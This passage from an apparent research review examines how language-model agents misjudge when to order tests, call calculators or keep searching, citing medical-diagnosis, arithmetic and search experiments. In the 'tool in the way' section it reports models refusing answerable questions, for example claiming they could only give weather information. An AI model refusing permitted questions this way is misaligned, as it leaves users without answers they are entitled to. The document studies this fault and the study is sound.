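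Reasoning made early answers far more common. With reasoning switched on, all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested answered too early in at least 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. This is surprising because reasoning greatly reduced errors in *When to Stop Asking*. The results may differ because Watanabe and colleagues asked directly which case had enough information, while Feng and colleagues left the model to decide when to act. A model that has just reasoned its way to a diagnosis may submit it without considering whether it has enough evidence.

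The order of the evidence also affected the final outcome, which changed in 29 to 53% of cases when Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the sufficient point. Much of this follows from stopping early, since a model that stops at the tenth finding will have seen different evidence in each order. A fairer comparison uses only cases in which the model reached the sufficient point in both orders and so had seen the same findings. Qwen3-8B hardly ever reached it. For the other eight models, the outcome still differed in 6 to 21% of these cases, although they gave the diagnoses similar probabilities in both orders. Some of this is probably general instability, because reassigning the letters that labelled the ten diagnoses changed 10 to 29% of outcomes.

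Feng and colleagues also built a system that separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. The model proposes a diagnosis using reference notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. A second call to the same model then checks whether the patient's findings support it, and the system waits for more evidence if they don't. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. Better timing of the submission was only part of the reason, since removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points on 200 cases, while removing the check lowered it by 3.5 to 9.

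### Tests with prices

In Feng and colleagues' test, the model faced no penalty for waiting and could not choose what it learned next. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) let models choose their own tests and added up the cost. The Microsoft team used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model started with a summary of two or three sentences and could then question the patient, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

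A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the first model asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so the first model must order a particular blood test rather than "blood work". It also doesn't interpret results or give hints. If a test does not appear in the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the file. At first Nori and colleagues had it reply that the result was not available, but this revealed which tests did not lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

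Each visit to the doctor costs $300, which covers any number of questions until the next order for tests. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts the final diagnosis as correct if the treatment would be largely the same.

Nori and colleagues also built a panel in which one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the disease ranked first. A fourth argues for cheaper alternatives and objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the others' work for consistency. In some versions, the panel also sees each test's estimated price and can cancel the test. The panel results below use OpenAI's o3 model.

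| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a budget, the panel was about as accurate as o3 alone for roughly 30% of the cost. The panel ran on the same model, so o3 could have been about as accurate without most of its spending. This doesn't show that most of its tests were useless, since each may have had some chance of changing the diagnosis when o3 ordered it. After reading some of the cases, Nori and colleagues concluded that o3 tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, not the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money.

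In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed it. The panel spent $795 in total. It saved money by asking a better question, which is different from knowing when to stop.

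The comparison is also somewhat unfair to o3. Its instructions were to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis", with no mention of prices. A model with no reason to limit spending may sensibly order any test that could help, so the $7,850 bill shows o3's default behavior rather than its ability to economize. Low spending wasn't a sign of good judgement either. The weaker models ordered few tests and got only 30 to 50% of cases right. Nori and colleagues call this a false economy, because these models never considered the diseases that further tests would have revealed.

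The physicians' score warrants even more caution because they were generalists facing cases the journal had chosen for their difficulty. They worked without the search engines and colleagues they could consult in practice. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference probably didn't favor the models, which tended to do better on those 56.

GPT-4o and o3 are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models would spend. A later study, *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), also used GPT-4o. It compared the model's own choice of tests with a method that estimates how far each test would shift the diagnosis and stops when no test would shift it enough. The study found that the model on its own favoured the same few tests for every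 patient.

None of the patients in Nori and colleagues' cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. In an ordinary clinic the right decision is often to order no tests, and a model that always looks for a rare disease could waste far more on tests there than it did on these cases.

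## Calling a calculator for sums the model can already do

A language model often calls a calculator for a sum it would have got right without one, whereas a doctor who orders a scan is usually unsure of the diagnosis. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "tool overuse" for relying on a tool when internal knowledge would have been enough. Zeng and colleagues measured how common this is by giving 16 models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic word problems. The tool was a Python interpreter, which runs short programs and can serve as a calculator.

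Each model first tried the problems eight times without tools. Problems with at least four correct answers counted as easy, and the rest as hard. Each model then tried the problems again with the option of using Python.

On easy problems the models made an average of 0.93 calls per problem. On hard problems the average was only 0.05 to 0.15 higher in each of the three groups: frontier models, models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, and ordinary open models. The table shows seven of the 16 models. Its last column covers all 1,319 problems, weighting the easy and hard scores by the number of problems of each kind.

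| Model | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Easy problems right, without and with Python | All problems right, without and with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3%, 95.0% | 95.3%, 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0%, 86.5% | 85.2%, 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3%, 94.2% | 96.3%, 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 | 99.2%, 97.6% | 96.1%, 94.6% |
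| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 88.6%, 39.4% | 77.3%, 34.2% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 1.83 | 89.9%, 96.9% | 82.0%, 92.0% |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98.1%, 91.8% | 94.9%, 88.8% |

Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-5.2 made one call for every ten easy problems, while ReTool-32B made about three per problem. The four models trained to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per easy problem, against 0.86 for the ordinary open models. Without ReTool-32B, the average for the tool-trained models would fall to 0.87, so this comparison is weak evidence that such training causes overuse.

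Problems were labelled "easy" in hindsight, and the label includes problems a model gets right only half the time, so a calculator could still help with some. But few of the easy problems were like that. GPT-5.2 got 99.3% of its answers to easy problems right, so even a perfect tool could raise its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Unless the model saves its calls for the few problems it finds difficult, a call is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth about 140 times what the call costs. A right answer may be worth that much on an invoice, but probably not on homework. Most of these calls are therefore better described as not worth their cost than as useless.

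The similar call rates on easy and hard problems are also weaker evidence of poor tool use than they seem, because a model may fail a word problem by misreading the question, which a calculator doesn't fix. GPT-5.2 improved only from 11% to 17% on its hard problems when it had Python.

Clearer examples of useless queries come from a test in which none of the available tools was relevant to the question. The right response was to answer in words or explain that the tools didn't apply. Zeng and colleagues found that frontier models called a tool anyway about 20% of the time, and open models 37.5% of the time.

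### How much accuracy really fell

Access to Python lowered accuracy on easy problems in all three groups, by an average of 3.3 points for the models trained to use tools, 6.8 for the frontier models and 14.5 for the ordinary open models. Two Llama models account for most of the drop among the ordinary open models, and the four Qwen models in that group lost only 2.5 points on average. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drops to the text that each call adds to the model's context, which can interfere with its reasoning without providing new information.

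Some of the fall may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the tool. Zeng and colleagues describe only one set of tries without tools, so they seem to have used the same eight tries both to sort the problems and to calculate the score for comparison. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time. It has a 64% chance of getting at least four of the eight tries right, and when it does, its recorded score averages 61%. On new tries it would average 50%, a fall of 11 points without any tool.

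The effect is small for the best models because they had few borderline problems. If all of GPT-5.2's recorded errors on easy problems came from problems it gets right half the time, there would be about 23 such problems among the 1,260, and a rerun would lower its score by about 0.2 points. Its score fell by 4.3 points. Under the same assumption, the scores of the models trained to use tools would fall by 1.9 points, more than half of the 3.3 points that Zeng and colleagues report.

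Accuracy over all 1,319 problems avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on selecting problems by score. Having Python lowered this accuracy in 13 of the 15 models for which Zeng and colleagues give the numbers of easy and hard problems, and the median change was a fall of about four points.

How far it would do so elsewhere is less certain, because some of the scores are odd. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 36% of the school problems right without tools, although it solved 22 of 59 much harder competition problems at least half the time. The program may have failed to read many of Haiku's answers. Qwen2.5-7B with Python got about 88% of the school problems right in this measurement but 61% in a later one in the same study.

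Another experiment, which did not sort the problems, supports the finding. Wu and colleagues gave seven models a version of the school problems with much larger numbers, once without a calculator and once with its use compulsory. Six models scored between 2 and 24 points lower with the calculator, while GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to 75%. But on plain multiplication, five of the seven became essentially perfect with the calculator. The models seem to have trouble turning a word problem into the right expression and using the result, which they may do worse through a tool than in their own working.

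In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 often called the calculator needlessly, though this did not reduce its accuracy. Without the calculator, it correctly answered 99% of products such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13. When it could choose whether to use the calculator, it did so for 66% of them and got practically all of them right, making about 66 calls for each extra correct answer. The calculator was free, so the needless calls wasted only time and computing.

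### Sorting problems by 1,024 tries

Eight tries give only a rough idea of what a model knows. For a second measurement, Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools and, separately, eight times with Python. They used the school problems and 60 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They sorted the problems into 11 bands by how often the model was right without tools. With so many tries, a problem is very unlikely to land in the wrong band by chance, so regression to the mean is no longer a serious concern.

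Zeng and colleagues found that Python calls did not consistently decline as a model's success rate without tools rose, though they presumably would if calls reflected the model's actual abilities. Qwen3-8B made about 2.2 calls per problem on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call on problems they solved less than 20% of the time. Python helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved 20 to 40% of the time without tools, and lowered its accuracy on those it solved more than about 80% of the time.

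These models therefore call tools too often on some problems and too rarely on others. The missing calls probably count as under-asking, at least for Gemini 3 Pro, whose score on hard competition problems rose from 24% to 39% with Python available. Simply discouraging calls doesn't solve this. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts against tool use cut calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and accuracy fell most on the hard tasks.

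Zeng and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that models misjudge their own knowledge, and suggest that models wrongly think they have already solved some of the hardest problems. But the number of calls doesn't show how the models estimated their chances, because a model that called Python by habit, without estimating anything, could also have a flat call rate.

The top band also consists mostly of school problems, while competition problems make up a larger share of the bottom band, so the call rates may partly reflect the type of mathematics. Qwen3-8B's 2.2 calls in the top band are hard to reconcile with its 0.56 calls per easy problem in the first measurement. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

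Other data suggest that models do distinguish somewhat between sums they can do and sums they can't. Cheng and colleagues gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems ranging from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations, with a calculator available. Under their ten-try rule for when a model needs the calculator, their counts give these call rates:

| Model | Called when it needed the calculator | Called when it did not |
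|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models called the calculator considerably more often on problems where they needed it, so their calls are some evidence of which problems they can't solve alone. But Qwen3-8B still made needless calls on 38% of all the problems, and both Llama models skipped the calculator on most of the problems where they needed it. A model's tendency to overuse or underuse tools can also differ between tools. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator, but on factual questions it skipped needed searches more often than it made needless ones. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, making too few calculator calls and too many searches.

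### Harm from a tool the model does not call

GPT-5.2's tool calls don't easily explain its fall in accuracy on easy problems. Its accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but it made only 0.10 calls per easy problem, so at most 10% of its attempts included a call. If the calls caused the whole fall, more than four in ten of those attempts would have had to go from right to wrong. Part of the harm may come from having the tool available, even when the model doesn't call it.

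*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using 500 questions in ten subjects that a model should be able to answer from internal knowledge. It paired each subject with a related tool that could not answer the questions. For example, one question asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, and the tool looked up the current weather in a city. Six models answered each question once without the tool and once with it available, and another model judged whether each answer was correct. The questions were the same both times, so regression to the mean can't explain a change in the overall score.

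| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Overall, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Tool calls can account for at most 8 of the 76 percentage points that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost. More often, the model declined to answer. Without the tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only whether the model avoided calling the irrelevant tool would have scored it at 92%.

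Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. Their evidence is that accuracy fell most in subjects where the tool did something close to what the question asked. For instance, a tool for definite integrals led several models to fail at indefinite ones. When the researchers added an instruction that tools are optional and do not limit the model's general knowledge, the overall share of right answers rose from 63.5% to 88%.

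The instruction had mixed effects on a second set of questions, which the models were meant to answer using the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool for 72% of these instead of 94%, and its share of right answers fell from 85% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 95% to 87%, although it called the tool as often as before. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 35% to 87%, and the average over the six models went up.

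An earlier successful call in the same conversation was a less reliable remedy. Making the tool available caused models to get 1,056 questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. After seeing the tool used for a suitable question, they answered 410 of these correctly again, but they also got 232 other questions wrong that they had until then answered correctly.

Two of the six models were almost unaffected, so having tools does not inevitably cause this fault. It differs from both overuse and under-asking, because the model neither makes a needless query nor skips a useful one. It also complicates the accuracy figures for overuse, because comparing a model's score with and without access to a tool measures the effect of its calls together with the effect of the tool's presence. Only comparing attempts with and without an actual call could begin to separate the two effects.

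### Whether models misjudge what they know

Before each problem, Cheng and colleagues asked their four models whether they needed a tool to solve it, yes or no. On arithmetic, the correlation between these answers and actual need was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On factual questions it was no higher than 0.19, and Llama-3.1-8B always answered no, although it needed a tool for more than a quarter of the questions.

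After the models answered, their next step on arithmetic contradicted the answer in only 2 to 20% of cases. This matches the misjudgement explanation, which predicts that a model will make a poor estimate and then act in line with it. But asking the models also changed whether they called the calculator on 18 to 49% of the sums, compared with just giving them the problem. So in ordinary use, a model may not act on the estimate it would give if asked, and may not make an estimate at all.

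Wu and colleagues compared models' reported need for help with their actual need and their use of web search, and found different faults in different models. GPT-OSS-120B was fairly accurate about whether it needed help but inaccurate about whether searching would improve its answer. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. The models' reports also varied with the wording of the question, so it is uncertain how well they reflect any estimate that guides the decision to search.

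Cheng and colleagues therefore trained one classifier to detect from a model's hidden states whether the model needed the tool, and another to predict whether the model would call it. In most of the cases where the model's behaviour didn't match its need, the first classifier still identified the need correctly, sometimes confidently. They call this a knowing-doing gap. If they are right, making models better at recognising when they need the tool would not be enough to stop the needless calls.

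"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what the classifier found. A sum with thirty terms is harder than one with two, and the hidden states are bound to reflect the sum's length, so a classifier can learn to predict failure from length even if the model never uses length to judge its own chances. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on this point is only correlational. They have stronger evidence about the decision to call the calculator, because they could change that decision by altering the hidden states along the direction the second classifier had found. This stopped at least 94% of the needless calls in the two models they tested.

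They also report that the directions for need and for calling are almost perpendicular at the point where the model chooses its next word. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports a plainer failure to carry out an intention. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When instructed to reason before acting, it described the calls it would make but never produced a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 48%. The gap between recognising whether a call is needed and acting accordingly can therefore cause too few calls as well as too many.

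Misjudgement is still a reasonable explanation for part of the overuse, given how poorly models state their own needs. But habit would produce much the same call rates. Zeng and colleagues reduced needless calls by training models to prefer right answers that used few calls, but such training could break a habit as easily as correct an estimate. A more informative test would be to tell a model how often it gets a given kind of sum right by itself. This should stop most of the needless calls if the model misjudges its ability, but would probably change little if it calls out of habit.

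## Searching on after judging the results useless

A broken search tool tests habit better than a calculator does, because a researcher can ask the agent whether each result helped and then watch what it does next. Zhang and colleagues used such a tool to distinguish three reasons an agent might keep searching: it mistakes bad results for good ones, it expects the next search to go better, or it recognises that searching isn't helping and carries on anyway.

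The experiment used 300 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, the agent could search a separate library of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. It could take up to eight actions, including submitting an answer. When a search failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's library, which was readable but almost never relevant. The search tool behaved in one of six ways: it worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or returned two good results and then failed. An agent does poorly if it gives up at the first bad result when the tool would have recovered, or if it keeps searching when the tool stays broken.

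After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked in the copy for a one-word judgment of the result, "useful" or "useless". The question and reply never appeared in the original conversation, so they could not affect what the agent did.

### Five useless results in a row

Most of the models that called 97 to 100% of the failed results useless usually recognized useful results. When a search first turned up a paragraph with a needed fact, four of the five models checked called it useful 77 to 98% of the time, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time.

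These judgments had little effect on what the agents did. With a tool that never worked, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and then answered only 1 of them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 282, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, Qwen2.5-7B answered 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Five of the seven agents therefore answered at most 7% of these questions. They nearly always searched until their actions ran out. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled that a man named Barlow was in a band, which was the kind of fact it needed, but it kept searching to the end.

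The models would have done better to stop searching. When Zhang and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after it had judged its search results useless for the fifth time, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. The three smallest models were right 15 to 17% of the time if they answered at that point and at most 7% if they kept searching.

### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent's success rate doesn't show what makes it stop. One agent may answer at the sixth action whatever it has found, another at the last possible step, and a third once enough evidence has built up against the tool. All three may get the same number of questions right. Checking whether agents answer more often after four or five failures than after one or two doesn't help either. When a tool fails from the start, the number of failures grows with the number of steps, so an agent that only counts steps also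 passes this check.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare agents at the same step. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. The first judged all five useless. The second judged its second result useful and the other four useless. Both have just seen a useless result and both have three actions left, but the first has a run of five useless results behind it and the second a run of three. The time-matched contrast is

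$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{an earlier result useful}),$$

with the step held fixed and the latest result useless in both cases. It is zero for an agent that stops by the clock or at the deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have piled up.

For the four open models without intervention, the contrast was between −2 and −11 percentage points. A negative contrast can be reasonable, because an agent that has already found a useful fact has more reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of a longer run of results judged useless separately from the effect of an earlier useful result. In the three smallest models, each further result judged useless lowered the chance of answering by only 1 or 2 percentage points, so the length of the run had almost no effect on whether the agents answered.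 The contrasts were also negative on 300 new questions.

### Telling the agents more

The basic instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions, that a missing answer counted as wrong, or that the agent could answer from memory. An agent could reasonably conclude that it should keep looking, so Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing information in stages. The table gives the share of questions each model got right, averaged over the six kinds of tool behaviour, with the time-matched contrast in percentage points in brackets.

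| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 19% (−11) | 26% (−2) | 45% (−6) | 51% (−7) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21% (−16) | 27% (−19) | 42% (−32) | 52% (+1) |
| Permission and a stated limit | 33% (−18) | 31% (−10) | 46% (−20) | 58% (0) |
| Permission, limit and a price per call | 33% (−18) | 32% (−17) | 46% (−19) | 58% (+9) |
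| Permission and a written stopping rule | 21% (−31) | 27% (+9) | 44% (−18) | 53% (+8) |
| Visible count of useless results | 36% (−24) | 27% (−14) | 43% (−15) | not tested |
| Rule enforced from outside | 24% (+33) | 33% (+37) | 47% (+33) | 57% (+33) |
| Stated limit and enforced rule | 38% (+21) | 34% (+27) | 48% (+20) | 58% (+19) |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it answer too soon. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real results.

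Telling the models the action limit and showing them a counter of actions left raised success for all four. But on questions where the tool failed, the three smallest models now gave most of their answers on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to sixteen actions, these models typically waited until the sixteenth. With a tool that never worked, Qwen3-8B went from 5.8 to 12.0 calls per question, and its success went from 20% to 18%. Under the enforced rule, it answered at the sixth action with either limit. Its average success in the table is nearly the same with the stated limit as with the enforced rule, though it stopped for different reasons.

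An agent loses nothing by waiting until its last action if searches are free, so a penalty for searching makes the test fairer. Zhang and colleagues told the agents that a right answer earned 1 point and that each search or lookup lost them 0.05. The three smallest models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted strongly, answering 98.5% of the questions on which the tool never worked. On the 200 questions used for this comparison, its average success rose from 52% to 66%, above the 61% it reached with the enforced rule. Some of this advantage comes from repairs to its output format that the earlier runs lacked, but formatting problems affected only about 5% of those runs. The timing of its answers hardly depended on the evidence, yet it recovered most of its losses once it was told how the scoring worked. Its poor result under the basic instructions is therefore weaker evidence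 of an inability to stop than the figure of 114 in 284 suggests.

The written rule told agents to stop after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. The models don't seem to have been losing count. When Zhang and colleagues wrote the running count into the conversation at every step and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering, Qwen2.5-7B did much better, but only by answering early in all cases.

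### A rule enforced from outside

In the last remedy, the program that runs the agent applies the rule itself. After five judgments of "useless" in a row, the program removes the search actions and leaves only the one that submits an answer. This guarantees the positive contrasts in the table, so only the success rates can show whether the rule helps. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a tool that never worked, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0% to 38% right answers. The three smallest models gained 13 to 20 points on a fact-checking task, where a blind guess is right half the time.

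A crude detector that flagged a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgment. Flagging results at random, equally often, did worse, but only by 1 to 3 points. Much of the gain seems to come from making the agent answer at some point before its actions run out.

Any fixed limit on failed calls can stop an agent just before the tool recovers. Zhang and colleagues chose a limit of five using practice questions on which the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. When the tool instead recovered after exactly five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. The two weaker models lost nothing, since they rarely reached a right answer in that situation even without the rule. When the tool recovered after four failures, no model's success rate fell significantly. The best limit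 depends on how long real tools stay broken, which these experiments didn't measure.

Outside control has also helped agents whose search tools work. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) found that when agents carried out long research tasks, most rounds of searching added little or nothing to the final result. They added a controller that tracks how much new material the searches bring in and how much of the topic they cover. The controller improved the results and cut unnecessary rounds.

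### Larger and search-trained agents

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception among the seven models. Zhang and colleagues did not save most of its judgments, so they compared tools that had failed from the start with tools that had failed from the third result on. At the same step, the model answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had failed from the start. But it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. With a tool that never worked, the rule raised the model's success rate from 40% to 51%. Across all six kinds of tool behaviour, the gain was too small to be sure of with 100 questions.

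Switching on reasoning made agents answer too early, as in the medical cases. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions where the tool never recovered, compared with 11% without it. It also gave up too early on a tool that would have recovered after two failures, answering 47% of those questions before getting any real result.

Training Search-R1 to search didn't teach it when to stop. Its developers trained it on questions of this kind with an outcome-only reward. With a dead tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures. The enforced rule raised its average success from 40.3% to 42.7%. Search-R1 also called 89% of real results useless, so its judgments can't show whether it kept searching despite recognizing that the tool was failing.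 Its training presumably included few broken tools, which would have given it little chance to learn to stop when a tool fails.

### How close this comes to information bias

People who order the ET scan can work out beforehand that neither result would change the treatment. The agents judged only the results they already had, and a bad result does not make the next search useless. The tool later recovered in three of the four behaviour patterns that begin with a failed search. After three failures, the chance of recovery was still one in two. There was no chance after a fourth, but nobody had told the agents this. Their early retries were therefore sensible, and the later ones were useless mainly in hindsight.

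Even an unlikely recovery can justify another search. Claude Haiku 4.5 got about 40% of answers right when forced to stop and 64% with a working tool. If the penalty for a search were 5% of the credit for a right answer, one more search would be worthwhile if it had about a one-in-five chance of securing that improvement. The chance would have to be higher if the agent still needed two facts. Under the basic instructions, searches had no stated penalty, so the agent's main mistake was using up its last action without answering, and it didn't know which action was the last.

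Expecting a recovery seems a poor explanation, on its own, for why the agents continued. In a separate copy of the conversation, Zhang and colleagues asked the three smallest models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, which would explain its persistence. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances if it answered at once, and Qwen2.5-7B overestimated them. But these two models rarely answered even when their own estimates favoured it. Llama-3.1-8B did so at 32 of 595 such decision points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. The probabilities a model states may not be the ones that guide its actions, if any do.

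A preference for information also explains the behavior poorly. In another version, the agents had a second search tool that always worked, which the instructions described as slower and more expensive. Agents searching to get information should have switched to it when the first tool didn't work. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 49%, compared with 73% for Qwen3-8B and 95% for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B seem more like agents repeating their last action. Feng and colleagues found something similar in the medical cases, where models waited less once they no longer saw a long record of their own decisions to wait.

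Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, argue in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that the model's judgment of the results is itself at fault. They collected 245 sets of search results that three people had agreed were irrelevant, so the right next step was a new search. They showed models each set either as the results of the model's own search or as material from outside. Almost all the models did better with the outside material, by roughly 15 to 30%. Models tended to open pages from their own search even when the summaries showed that the search had failed. But the test recorded only the model's next action, not its verdict on the results, so it can't show whether the model misjudged the results or judged them correctly and ignored that judgment.

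In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the models could see their own searches when they gave their one-word verdicts, and they were nearly always right, but the verdicts were easy because the failed searches returned unrelated paragraphs. When those searches returned paragraphs on the right topic instead, the models called them useless 84 to 97% of the time, and after five such verdicts they gave an answer on 2 to 23% of questions. Misjudgement probably explains more of the persistence in ordinary searching, where bad results are seldom so obviously bad, though not all of it.

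Cheng and colleagues also improved behaviour by using their classifier for tool need to force or block calls, instead of leaving the decision to the model. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B's decisions that did not match its need from 42% to 9% on new arithmetic problems, and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. The result fits the view that models fail to use information they already have. It doesn't prove it, because the researchers trained the classifier on examples labelled with the right decision, and the model never had those labels.

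### Questions that no search can answer

Even a working tool can't find an answer that doesn't exist. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions have unknown answers ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some lack a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The right response is to abstain, by admitting ignorance, pointing out the mistake or asking what the user means. Each unanswerable question had an answerable counterpart, usually similar in wording and length.

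Across nine models, a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 56% to 69% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstentions fell by more than half. The rate for the other eight fell by an average of only 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

Searching made the answer worse in one worked case, where GPT-4o-mini was asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it replied that dragons are mythical. With search, it found two lizards called water dragons and offered them as animals that might eat the rat. Only 13 to 22% of the passages that agents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no good answer, because people mostly write down what is known.

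To weigh accuracy against expense, Xie and colleagues measure tokens per correctness. A token is a word or part of a word, and is the unit by which companies charge for their models. If the model writes $g$ tokens, reads $x$ tokens and makes $s$ searches on a question, the measure is

$$\frac{\text{sum of } (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s) \text{ over all questions}}{\text{number of correct responses}},$$

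where a correct abstention counts as a correct response. A question on which the model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice costs 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. If the model gets half of such questions right, it spends 3,400 tokens per correct response. The weight of 500 looks too low. Xie and colleagues quote a price of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million written tokens, at which one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens.

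On average, search doubled the number of tokens per correct response, from 382 to 765. With search, the figure was 828 for GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, 1,020 for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and about 38,900 for a version of o4-mini built for long research tasks. Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes over-searching worse, but their measure also counts the tokens used for reasoning. On questions the models answered correctly, o4-mini made half as many searches as GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 per question against 0.83.

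Varying the number of searches allowed to o4-mini gives better evidence of excessive searching. Its accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 57.4% with no search to 59.9% with one and 60.9% with three. Raising the limit to 19 lowered accuracy slightly, to 60.1%, and nearly doubled the tokens used per correct response, from 4,661 to 9,120. Abstention fell from 52% to 46% as the limit rose from zero to 19.

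In another analysis, Xie and colleagues cut each successful run short to find the fewest searches that would have given a correct response. The models had made about 70% more searches than that minimum. The minimum can only be known in hindsight and includes lucky early guesses, so the comparison overstates how many searches an agent with good judgment could avoid.

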